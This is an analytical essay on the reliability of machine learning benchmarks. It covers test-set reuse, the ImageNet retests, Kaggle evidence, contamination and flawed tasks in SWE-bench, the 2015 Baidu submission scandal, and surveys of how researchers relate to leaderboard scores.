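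Researchers may focus on a few datasets simply because they need shared data to compare their methods. Large datasets are also expensive to build, and some need medical records or driving logs that few institutions hold. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is "necessary and healthy". Concentration does more harm when the shared data is a poor fit for the eventual users. Face recognition researchers relied on eight main datasets, many with significant racial and gender biases, while police forces were starting to use the technology. Companies, the American military or the Chinese government had exclusively funded four of the eight.

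The institutions that build popular datasets could steer the field towards their own interests, although Koch and colleagues say they did not test this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues more directly that the people who decide how to evaluate AI also build the systems and profit when others adopt them. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt credits benchmarks with the field's progress but is persuaded by the similar claim that they favour big technology companies. Recent benchmarks also cover a narrow range of subjects. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) reports that many prominent ones mostly test science, technology, engineering and mathematics, even though their creators claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, so someone who wants help writing to a landlord would learn little from the scores.

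### The benchmark lottery

Many benchmarks combine several tasks into one average, and the choice of tasks can determine which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues call this the benchmark lottery. The invented scores below show how it works.

| Model | Question answering | Inference | Pronouns | Word senses | Average of all four | Question answering and inference only | Pronouns and word senses only |
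|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | **84** | 70 | 72 | 79.0 | **87** | 71 |
| B | 82 | 80 | **84** | 74 | **80.0** | 81 | 79 |
| C | 76 | 78 | 80 | **84** | 79.5 | 77 | **82** |

Model B is the state of the art if the benchmark includes all four tasks. Model A would be if the designers had left out pronouns and word senses, and Model C would be if they had kept only those two. Averaging also favours models that do fairly well on every task. Model A is the best at two of the four tasks but comes last overall, so the ranking is a poor guide for a user who only wants a model to answer questions.

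Dehghani and colleagues did the same exercise with real scores. They took more than 55 models that other researchers had run on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE collection of language tasks, and ranked them on different combinations of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and the top three places varied far more. Many of the models were variations on the Transformer, so their scores may have been close enough for small differences to reorder them. Even so, a paper's claim to the top place on SuperGLUE depends partly on the choice of those eight tasks.

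Giving up standard tests would not solve the problem. Researchers who work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have agreed on fewer common tests. Dehghani and colleagues point out that these researchers are freer to choose tests on which their own method does well. A fixed set of tasks at least prevents that.

### Ideas that have yet to prove themselves

Koch and Peterson claim that competition for scores narrowed the field to a single approach. They searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, for keywords related to five approaches to AI. They estimated how quickly researchers were producing papers on each approach, and when that rate changed significantly. Work on neural networks increased sharply in 2013. The other approaches, which had been serious competitors in the 2000s, "effectively faded away".

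"Faded" is a strong word for what the data show, because researchers kept publishing about these methods at a roughly constant rate while the field grew quickly. If a method is the subject of 100 papers every year while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 10,000, its share drops from 5% to 1%. It has lost influence, and probably most of the new students, but people are still working on it.

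Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop very productively but gives up variety. They attribute it partly to career incentives. If researchers need a state-of-the-art score to publish in the best places, their safest choice is to slightly improve the method that already has the best score. An anonymous Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power is the easiest path because it guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

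Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks could not have narrowed the field alone. Benchmarking spread from 1987, and for the next 25 years several families of methods flourished, each popular for a time. The field narrowed only when graphics chips and very large datasets let neural networks pull ahead. Koch and Peterson accept this and treat hardware, data and large technology companies' money as joint causes. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a paper on the same history, describes a "symbiosis": benchmarks made accuracy the measure of progress, large neural networks were exceptionally accurate, and their opacity made it harder to judge them any other way.

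The publication data therefore show only a correlation. Nobody can observe the field with the same chips and data but no leaderboards, so we don't know how much competition for scores contributed to the narrowing. Some of the narrowing may not be a problem, since researchers should move to a better method when they find one.

Benchmarks have also helped unfashionable ideas gain acceptance. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a team from the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that many linguists dismissed as "dumb engineering". It narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University system built on hand-written rules. The statistical approach won decisively the next year, and the field began to take it seriously.

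A shared test helps an unpopular idea that already works more than one that will take years to work. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Sobhan Lotfi and colleagues, is about the slower kind. It borrows the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another, as when bones in the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can find second uses too, but only if somebody has kept working on them in the meantime. In a field that judges work by scores, a new approach has to compete almost immediately with methods that other people have spent years tuning.

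The examples given for this argument are less conclusive than the argument itself. Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s, when better hardware, data and training methods let neural systems compete. Benchmarks may have delayed this change, but benchmark results later confirmed it. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim that its method was better than existing ones, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

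Both ideas survived, so we can't use them to estimate how many others the field has lost. An idea abandoned because it scored poorly would leave no famous paper to cite. Lotfi and colleagues also cite research showing that AI work has concentrated on fewer themes, and that work involving companies tends to be less varied than academic work. They blame benchmark culture for the narrowing, but this evidence supports blaming the companies at least as much.

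In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) suggests why researchers might be reluctant to wait for a slow idea. Eighteenth-century writers often wrote of "the present state of the art", and in machine learning the phrase still refers to the present, meaning the model that tops the ranking today. Campolo proposes that benchmarks calmed a quarrelsome field by letting people set aside deep disagreements about intelligence and agree on a ranking. He also quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who called repeated training and testing "addictive" and compared it to a gambling game.

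Campolo also proposes that benchmarks teach researchers to expect continued small improvements. A new model beats the current best by a little, then another beats that one. When scores approach the maximum, somebody designs a harder test and the process repeats. Researchers can continue this way indefinitely without agreeing on a long-term goal, and an idea that needs ten years of poor scores has no obvious place in the process.

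Campolo offers both proposals as hypotheses for other scholars to develop. Neural networks are a partial counterexample, because LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and a small group of collaborators kept working on them through the late 1990s and early 2000s, when most of the field preferred methods that were easier to train.

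## Do higher scores still mean real progress?

If a higher score reliably meant a better model, chasing scores might be worth the loss of some theory and some variety. The student who wanted to know whether machines could understand language would get closer to an answer by raising scores, whatever she thought about day to day. Value capture would also do less harm, because it matters little that a captured person doesn't check the metric as long as the metric tracks what she cares about.

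That is the best defence of benchmarks, but statisticians had good reasons to doubt it. As *Datasets* recounts, a 1973 textbook warned that repeatedly refining a program after testing it on the same data amounts to "training on the testing data". In 2017 a standard textbook still advised researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of their analysis. Machine learning researchers instead published their test sets online. Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because in theory they shouldn't have worked.

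### How many models can share a test set?

A model's true accuracy is the share of answers it would get right on an endless supply of examples like those in the test. The test only estimates this, since a model can be lucky or unlucky with the particular items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much luck can matter. For one model and n test items, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For k models, the chance that at least one measurement is off by more than ε is at most k times that. Setting this chance equal to d and solving for ε gives a margin of error:

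ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, all k measured accuracies lie within ε of the truth. For 1,000 models and d = 0.05, ln(2k/d) is ln(40,000), or about 10.6, so:

n = 50,000: ε = √(10.6 / 100,000) = 0.010, or about 1 point
n = 500: ε = √(10.6 / 1,000) = 0.103, or about 10 points

Researchers usually test ImageNet models on 50,000 pictures, while SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, has 500 problems. The number of models tested hardly affects the margin of error, which depends on the logarithm of that number. Testing a million models on 50,000 pictures would only raise the margin to 1.3 points. These are worst-case margins. Two models tested on the same items tend to get many of the same ones wrong, so the test can often detect a smaller difference between them.

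The guarantee holds only if researchers finalized all the models before seeing any scores. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about a subject takes a test of 500 true-or-false statements. He submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses and learns each sheet's score. He then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half and answers each statement by majority vote of all the sheets. His final sheet will get about 87% right, although on new statements he would still get 50%. The formula's margin for 1,000 sheets was 10 points, but this sheet's score is 37 points too high because he used the other sheets' scores to build it. On a test of 50,000 statements, the same method would get him only about 54.5%.

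Researchers don't submit random guesses, but when they hill climb on a test set, they also use each score to decide what to try next. Adaptive overfitting is the term for gains that come from this reuse and don't carry over to new data. A company that tries many private versions of a model on a public ranking and publishes only the best one also gets a higher place partly by luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that reusing a test set doesn't always invalidate a score, though it can substantially widen the margin of error. We can't work out from the theory how much ordinary research habits inflate scores, so we have to test old models on new data.

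### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the original ones, then hired online workers to pick out those that matched each category, using the original instructions. This produced a set of 10,000 pictures. For CIFAR-10, they made a set of 2,000, with two of the researchers taking the place of the students who had labelled the first set. The team then used both sets to test models from about a decade of research.

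Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Some of the ImageNet results were:

| Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On a more lenient measure that allows five guesses per picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The lower score is between those of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competition winners, so the drop equals about five years of progress.

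Chance can't explain this, since luck would rarely move a score by more than a point on 10,000 pictures. Either researchers had overfitted to the old tests or the new pictures were harder. To tell which, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer ones came after more years of tuning against the same test, so if overfitting were the cause, their lead should have shrunk on fresh pictures. It grew. A straight line fits the results closely:

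ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old ImageNet test would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one, so a ten-point lead would grow to about eleven. Years of competition on a public test produced real improvements, at least on pictures of this kind.

Recht and colleagues also found that the difficulty of a test can easily change. In building ImageNet, workers selected the pictures in a grid that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. Some pictures were selected by nearly every worker and others by only a majority. The team made three versions of the new test, all with correct labels, that differed in how often workers had selected the pictures. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least often selected pictures, 3.2 points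 lower on the middle version, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most often selected pictures. That 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet neural networks they tested.

We can therefore infer little from an accuracy of 83% on ImageNet about how often a model would be right elsewhere. *Datasets* concludes that nobody can call a figure for the best accuracy in image classification true or false without specifying the test, because accuracy depends so heavily on which pictures are in it. Claims that models had overtaken people are doubtful for the same reason. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures that models most often got wrong as on the old ones.

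The results don't completely rule out overfitting. Reusing the test might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Recht and colleagues point out that detecting this would require a fresh test set drawn at random from the same pool as the old one, and nobody had set one aside.

### Evidence from Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, does keep such data back. Like Netflix in its contest, it runs a public leaderboard on one part of the test data and picks the winner by scores on another, private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Because most organisers split the data at random, a public score well above the private one would suggest overfitting rather than harder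 private data.

They found very little of it. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, they averaged the difference between public and private scores over all submissions. Most of these averages were within two points of zero, with about as many below zero as above, as expected from chance. Of the five competitions with bigger gaps, four had test sets that were very small or in effect very small (in one, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people), and in the fifth the split wasn't random. The most popular competition received 35,247 submissions and showed no large effect.

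Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private accuracy differed slightly, by about one percentage point, in two of the four biggest competitions, though in one of these the private score was higher. A stricter statistical test also showed more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

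Kaggle may be a favourable case, because its contestants know that hidden data will decide the prize, which gives them good reason not to tune too closely to the public leaderboard. A researcher who wants to publish a record on a public test has less reason to avoid this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores still generally rise together, with considerable variance. Final places can still change a lot when hundreds of contestants are almost tied, because tiny differences in score are enough to reorder them.

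### Why did reuse do so little damage?

Hardt's explanation starts from an algorithm that he and Avrim Blum proposed in *The Ladder* (2015), after Kaggle contestants had complained of inflated public scores. The algorithm compares each submitted model's score with the best one so far. If the new score is higher by a set margin, the algorithm reports it. Otherwise it repeats the old record. The contestant with the 1,000 random sheets would gain almost nothing from such a leaderboard, because his trick depends on knowing whether each sheet scored slightly above or below half. Blum and Hardt proved that the reported record stays accurate even when contestants base each submission on earlier feedback.

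Researchers may follow a similar rule without intending to. They mostly publish models that clearly beat the record, and other researchers build on those and ignore the rest. If so, the preference for state-of-the-art results that critics blame for narrowing the field also helped keep its test sets usable. The resemblance is loose, though, because researchers with a copy of the test set see every score, including those of the many versions they never publish.

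Another possible reason is that the models were too alike. Researchers trained most of them by the same procedure on the same images, so they had few chances to find one that did well on the test by luck alone. Recht and colleagues say their data provide little evidence for one explanation over the other.

Whatever the reason, the rankings held up on quite different data. Hardt reports that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that the ranking of models, rather than their scores, is the main thing others can learn from a benchmark. *Position*, the 2025 paper against giving AI systems tests made for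 humans, accepts this for models trained on the same data and tested on related tasks.

### Unfair comparisons

A test can measure two models accurately and still mislead if someone tuned one much more carefully than the other. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar customers had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

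Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim reported something similar in 2020, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a model to place similar things close together, such as two photographs of the same species of bird. Papers in the area often claimed to more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods. Some gave the new method a stronger underlying network than the old one, or chose settings using the test set. When the three researchers compared methods under equal conditions, they found that the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

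None of this requires dishonesty. A researcher may spend three months tuning her own method and copy the rival's score from an old paper. She would need to give the rival a fair chance to learn which method is better, but a weak rival helps her if she only wants the top score in the table, and reviewers who look mainly at the table may never ask how the rival was tuned. Researchers also seldom run the statistical tests that would show whether a lead is larger than chance would explain. *Datasets* cites a 2021 paper arguing that many state-of-the-art claims in language and vision fail such tests.

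These studies are consistent with the ImageNet evidence because they concern a different kind of comparison. Recht and colleagues ran every model themselves on the same images. The models spanned a decade, and the leader scored more than 25 points above AlexNet. A typical paper claims a lead of a point or two over rivals that its authors had no interest in improving. Even in the rebuilt ImageNet test, the model that had been fourth, 0.4 points behind the leader, moved into first place.

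### What changed with language models

ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same pictures, so a better score pointed to a better method. Language models are trained on web text that may include the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. A higher score may then come from exposure to the test during training rather than from a better method.

Hardt suggests correcting for unequal preparation by training every model a little further on the same practice material before testing it. This would reduce the advantage of models that had already trained on plenty of similar exercises. But it requires access that companies don't always give, and it ranks the adapted models rather than the ones people use.

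He also warns that rankings across many tasks can depend on models that have no chance of winning. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats Model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. Two weak models then enter, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, so its average place becomes 2.0 and B leads with 1.67, even though neither A nor B has changed.

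Language tests also saturate quickly. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Simon Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores in language and vision by the shape of their curves. In 378, scores came close to their ceiling early and then barely moved. Near the ceiling, models' scores differ less, and more of the remaining gains come from quirks of the particular test. The ceiling may be well below 100%, because some of the test's own answers are wrong.

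### SWE-bench Verified

All of these problems came together in SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023. Each task is a real request, taken from the code-sharing website GitHub, to fix or change one of 12 Python programs. The model gets the request and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a change that passes two sets of hidden tests. One set checks that the change works, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

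Some of those hidden tests were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released them in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). AI companies soon made the score a standard part of their launches. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

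OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. The company had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the request never mentioned. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the request didn't ask for. A request might describe one bug when the original programmer had fixed three, and the tests covered all three.

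That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The real limit may be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

A model could pass some of the flawed tests if it had memorized the original fix. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the request left out, and placed it in roughly the right later version of the program. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per problem trying to draw out memorized details from a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Claude's output included a programmer's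 comment word for word, and Gemini's included a fix with its line numbers.

GPT-5 had access to the correct answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI did not say how many points this added to their scores, but it found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they knew what the unfair tests required. So as a score nears the ceiling, more of it may come from memory.

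OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it. Epoch runs only the 484 problems that work on its own system, so published scores can be based on different sets of problems.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

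In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Many of the faults were familiar from SWE-bench Verified, but the engineers also found that 9.4% of all tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, which means broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

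The published figures show that it did. A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 tasks. The engineers found only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed must have been broken. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. Some of these passes may be legitimate solutions that happened to satisfy a bad test, but nobody can tell which from the score.

The same figures suggest that much of the improvement was real. Even if the best model passed all 249 broken tasks, it must also have passed 338 sound ones. The best model eight months earlier had passed about 170 tasks in total, so the number of sound tasks solved at least nearly doubled. Memorized solutions could explain part of that gain, as could broken tasks that the filter missed, but these effects would have to be very large to cancel it.

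### Which scores to trust

Rankings are best supported when the models learned from the same data and took a large test, as on ImageNet, and the gap between two models is comfortably wider than the margin of error. Someone choosing a design for a new image classifier can rely on such a ranking even if her images look rather different from those in the test. She should first check that all the candidates were tuned with similar care, and she should trust the order of the top three less.

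Very few scores can be trusted as absolute measures. A private Kaggle score comes close if the test set is large and the organisers split the data at random, but it only predicts accuracy on more data from the same source. To find out how often a model will be right in their own work, users need a fresh sample of that work with correct answers. A few hundred examples would give a useful estimate for a single model. With 500 examples, the margin is about six points at 95% confidence.

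Recent scores on SWE-bench Verified aren't reliable in either way, at least for telling the leading models apart. The same is true of a narrow lead on a public test when companies don't disclose their training data, and of a paper's one-point gain over competing methods that nobody retuned. A rise as steep as the one on SWE-bench Pro is still evidence that models got better at programming, but the final score of 80.3% is a poor estimate of how much real programming work they can do.

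## Are researchers captured, or do they play along?

Plenty of researchers know that a one-point lead on a public test means little, and still work hard to get one. Some may have come to want the score for its own sake. Others may only want what it brings them, such as a publication or a job. Suppose four researchers each publish a record score on the same test of how models handle pronouns:

- Ana uses the score as a tool (controlled use). She tells friends that the test is handy for catching mistakes. She counts the year as a success if she understands pronouns better at the end of it.
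- Ben wants the rewards (strategic compliance). He tells friends that the test is silly but that reviewers expect it. He is pleased with the year because he got a paper out of it, and doesn't imagine that he learned much.
- Chloe says she wants to understand language, and may well complain that the field is obsessed with scores (application capture). But when she asks herself whether the year went well, she looks at her score.
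- Dev wants the record and says so (wholesale capture). The year was a success because he holds it.

Only Ana would fix the test if it turned out to be poor, and only Ben would drop it if the rewards stopped. A survey could identify Dev, but Ana, Ben and Chloe might all give the same answers. To tell Ben from Chloe, we would have to see how they judge research when they have nothing to gain from the score.

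### Baidu and the ImageNet server

In 2015 the press reported what it called machine learning's first cheating scandal, in the ImageNet competition. Teams could send their models' answers to a server, which scored them on 100,000 pictures. The organisers kept the correct answers secret and allowed two submissions a week.

According to a notice from ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. A limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. The team submitted more than 40 times in one five-day period in March.

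The extra submissions could have helped in two ways. The team could submit many nearly identical models and keep whichever scored best, and it could use the scores to decide which methods to develop further. The first would improve the reported error rate only slightly, but Baidu's lead over Google was about as small. On 100,000 pictures, luck typically shifts an error rate of about 5% by 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good models would look nearly 0.2 points better than it was if their mistakes were unrelated, and less if they mostly got the same pictures wrong. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) gives error rates of 4.8% for Google in February and 4.58% for Baidu in May.

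The organisers told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Baidu first called the extra submissions a mistake. After an internal inquiry, it announced that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the submission limit, and that it had dismissed him.

Ren Wu, who led the team, told AIwire that the accusation of cheating was baseless and that he had taken the limit to mean two submissions per person. By his count, that would have allowed the paper's five authors about 260. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week, and said he had apologised at his managers' request. His reading of the rule doesn't explain why five authors needed at least 30 accounts. Still, *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), a commentary by a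 machine learning researcher, found his account quite plausible. It distinguished between checking scores too often in order to learn about a model and doing so to game the competition, and called on Baidu to publish any further evidence.

Even if the team did set out to game the test, that would not show that anyone on it was captured. An employee who ties his step counter to his dog to win an office prize knows that he hasn't walked anywhere. He can plan the trick only because he sees that the step count and the exercise are different things. Baidu had a similar outside reason to want a record. According to the commentary, the company had invested heavily in a supercomputer and entered the competition to show what it could do.

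Wu also told AIwire "I am confident we are the best", and pointed to record results on five other benchmarks. This is weak evidence that he was captured, in the sense of equating being the best with having the best scores, because anyone defending his reputation in public will cite whatever his audience accepts as proof.

Captured researchers may never break a rule. A researcher can keep to a limit of two submissions a week and still judge each week by the result. Submission limits and bans protect the test from people like the man with the dog, but they wouldn't change how she judges her work.

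### What NLP researchers believe about each other

A survey is better evidence about ordinary researchers than a scandal is. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with about 30 contested statements, and what share of the field's active researchers they thought would agree. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified.

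In one survey, 88% of the respondents who took a side agreed, at least weakly, that the field currently "focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks". On average, respondents guessed that 65% of their colleagues would agree.

Researchers can easily overestimate how much their colleagues trust benchmarks. They seldom hear each other's private opinions on the subject, but they often read each other's papers, and most of those include a table of scores. Readers can't tell whether a researcher believes in the table or added it only because reviewers expect one. They take it as evidence that the field believes in scores, and put tables in their own papers. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Michael and colleagues describe how it may lead a young researcher to avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it.

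Part of the gap may come from guesswork, since people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. These respondents did so on other lopsided questions too. For example, only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically every important problem in the field, but the average guess was that 47% did.

The 88% is therefore more informative than the gap, and it counts against wholesale capture. People who had taken the score as their goal would have little reason to complain that the field pursues it too much. In the same survey, 67% thought most research published in NLP was of dubious scientific value, an odd view for people who regard a published record as success in itself.

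The gap helps explain why researchers would go along with the test anyway. Ben, the strategic researcher, can do so without believing in it, as long as he thinks the people who judge his papers do. The survey suggests that researchers overestimate that belief. Those judgements also matter a lot to their careers, since 89% described their jobs as publication-oriented.

The survey has serious limits. The statement is about "the field", so a respondent could agree with it and still think her own use of benchmarks was about right. She could also agree that benchmarks get too much attention without thinking they are useless. The sample was also skewed. About 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

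Most respondents (73%) were also academics, some of whom may have disliked the contest mainly because they could no longer win it. People who thought the field focused too much on benchmarks also tended to think it focused too much on making models bigger, and those who objected to the focus on size tended to think private companies had too much influence.

### Eight researchers at Waterloo

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they use public rankings of large language models. The researchers were recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada. Three worked in NLP, two in human–computer interaction, two in systems and privacy, and one in another area. Their main finding was that all eight researchers distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

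But five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. A chart in the paper shows six participants, not eight, both distrusting and using leaderboards, and only three using one to narrow down their options. Seven chose models mainly on their colleagues' advice, and one NLP researcher put its share at 90%.

People can use a ranking they distrust without much contradiction. One participant described the rankings as "a prior" for limiting the search, and most of the eight tried models themselves before choosing one. This is a controlled and fairly sensible use of a proxy.

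When they talked about publishing, however, all three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect authors to compare their methods with the state of the art, and one called this "a tradition". None of the other five reported this pressure. Reviewers in human–computer interaction accept papers that use older models, and those in systems and privacy care more about formal proofs. So the same researcher may treat a ranking as a hint when choosing a tool and as a requirement when writing a paper. This fits strategic compliance well. But comparing a new method with the best existing one is also good scientific practice, and the complaint about reviewers would be stronger if they had insisted that the new method win.

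Eight interviews can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is. If three of the eight people report pressure, the chance that they would be the three NLP researchers is 1 in 56, so the split is probably not a coincidence. The split is much weaker evidence about NLP as a whole. If only 37% of NLP researchers felt this pressure, three drawn at random would still all report it about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05), so we can't confidently rule out a figure that low.

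These three were not chosen at random either. The sample consisted of students and postdoctoral researchers from one university, recruited partly through personal contacts. One master's student conducted and interpreted all the interviews. The participants described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their accounts.

### What reviewers do

Authors have an obvious motive for chasing scores that they don't believe in. Reviewers have much less motive to demand those scores, because they work for free and are usually anonymous. If a reviewer who deplores the focus on benchmarks still rejects a paper because it falls short of the state of the art, application capture can explain the decision more easily than strategic compliance can.

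*What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020) offers an explanation of how this could happen. Whether a paper is good is a difficult question with vague criteria, and reviewers have too many papers to read. So they answer an easier question, whether the paper's method beats the state of the art, which they can check by looking at a table. *Position*, a 2024 paper by Florian Karl and colleagues about unsuccessful experiments, makes a similar argument about machine learning in general. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance and novelty, and reviewers try to do so, but performance has become an "easily measurable stand-in" for a paper's worth.

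That is close to a definition of application capture, but it is an argument, not a measurement. Karl and colleagues admit that they have had papers rejected by reviewers for lacking competitive results.

In 2021 the reviewing guidelines for the main NLP conferences gained a list of reviewing shortcuts to avoid, including "not SOTA". Such shortcuts were the most common problem that authors flagged in the reviews they received, according to ACL (2023). *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives their share as 24.3% of all reported problems. But authors complained most about reviews with low scores, so the figure partly reflects disappointment. It also doesn't show how many complaints were about "not SOTA".

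Purkayastha and colleagues used a language model to pick out criticisms that might be shortcuts from 684 reviews from 2022. Researchers with reviewing experience then sorted 500 of these criticisms into types. The most common was a demand for extra experiments without a proper justification, followed by complaints that the work wasn't novel and that the English was poor. Criticism for falling short of the state of the art was not in the top three. The ranking is rough because the researchers often disagreed about how to sort the criticisms. Their agreement was 0.31 at first and 0.52 with improved instructions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

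This is only weak evidence against the idea that reviewers mostly judge papers by scores. As Karl and colleagues point out, researchers may quickly abandon a method that doesn't beat the state of the art, because they expect reviewers to reject it. Reviewers would then see few papers on such methods and rarely need to object to low scores, even if they did judge mostly by scores. Some of the demands for extra experiments may also have been demands for results on more benchmarks.

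Purkayastha and colleagues also had people rewrite reviews, some with the shortcuts labelled and some without. Judges found the reviews rewritten with labels more comprehensive and more useful to authors. This suggests that reviewers still have richer standards and can apply them when someone points out a shortcut, which fits haste better than capture. But the reviews came from an existing collection, so the people rewriting them probably hadn't written them, and it is easier to see a shortcut in someone else's work.

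Application capture could also affect which projects people choose and when they consider a project a success. Karl and colleagues cite a 2021 review of machine learning models meant to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The review found 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 most promising in detail, and concluded that none of the models was clinically useful. Many of the researchers behind these models presumably wanted to help patients. Someone who used accuracy only as a tool would have asked early whether a hospital could use the result. But the researchers were working in a hurry, and some may have wanted a timely publication more than a usable model, so the case fits strategic compliance too.

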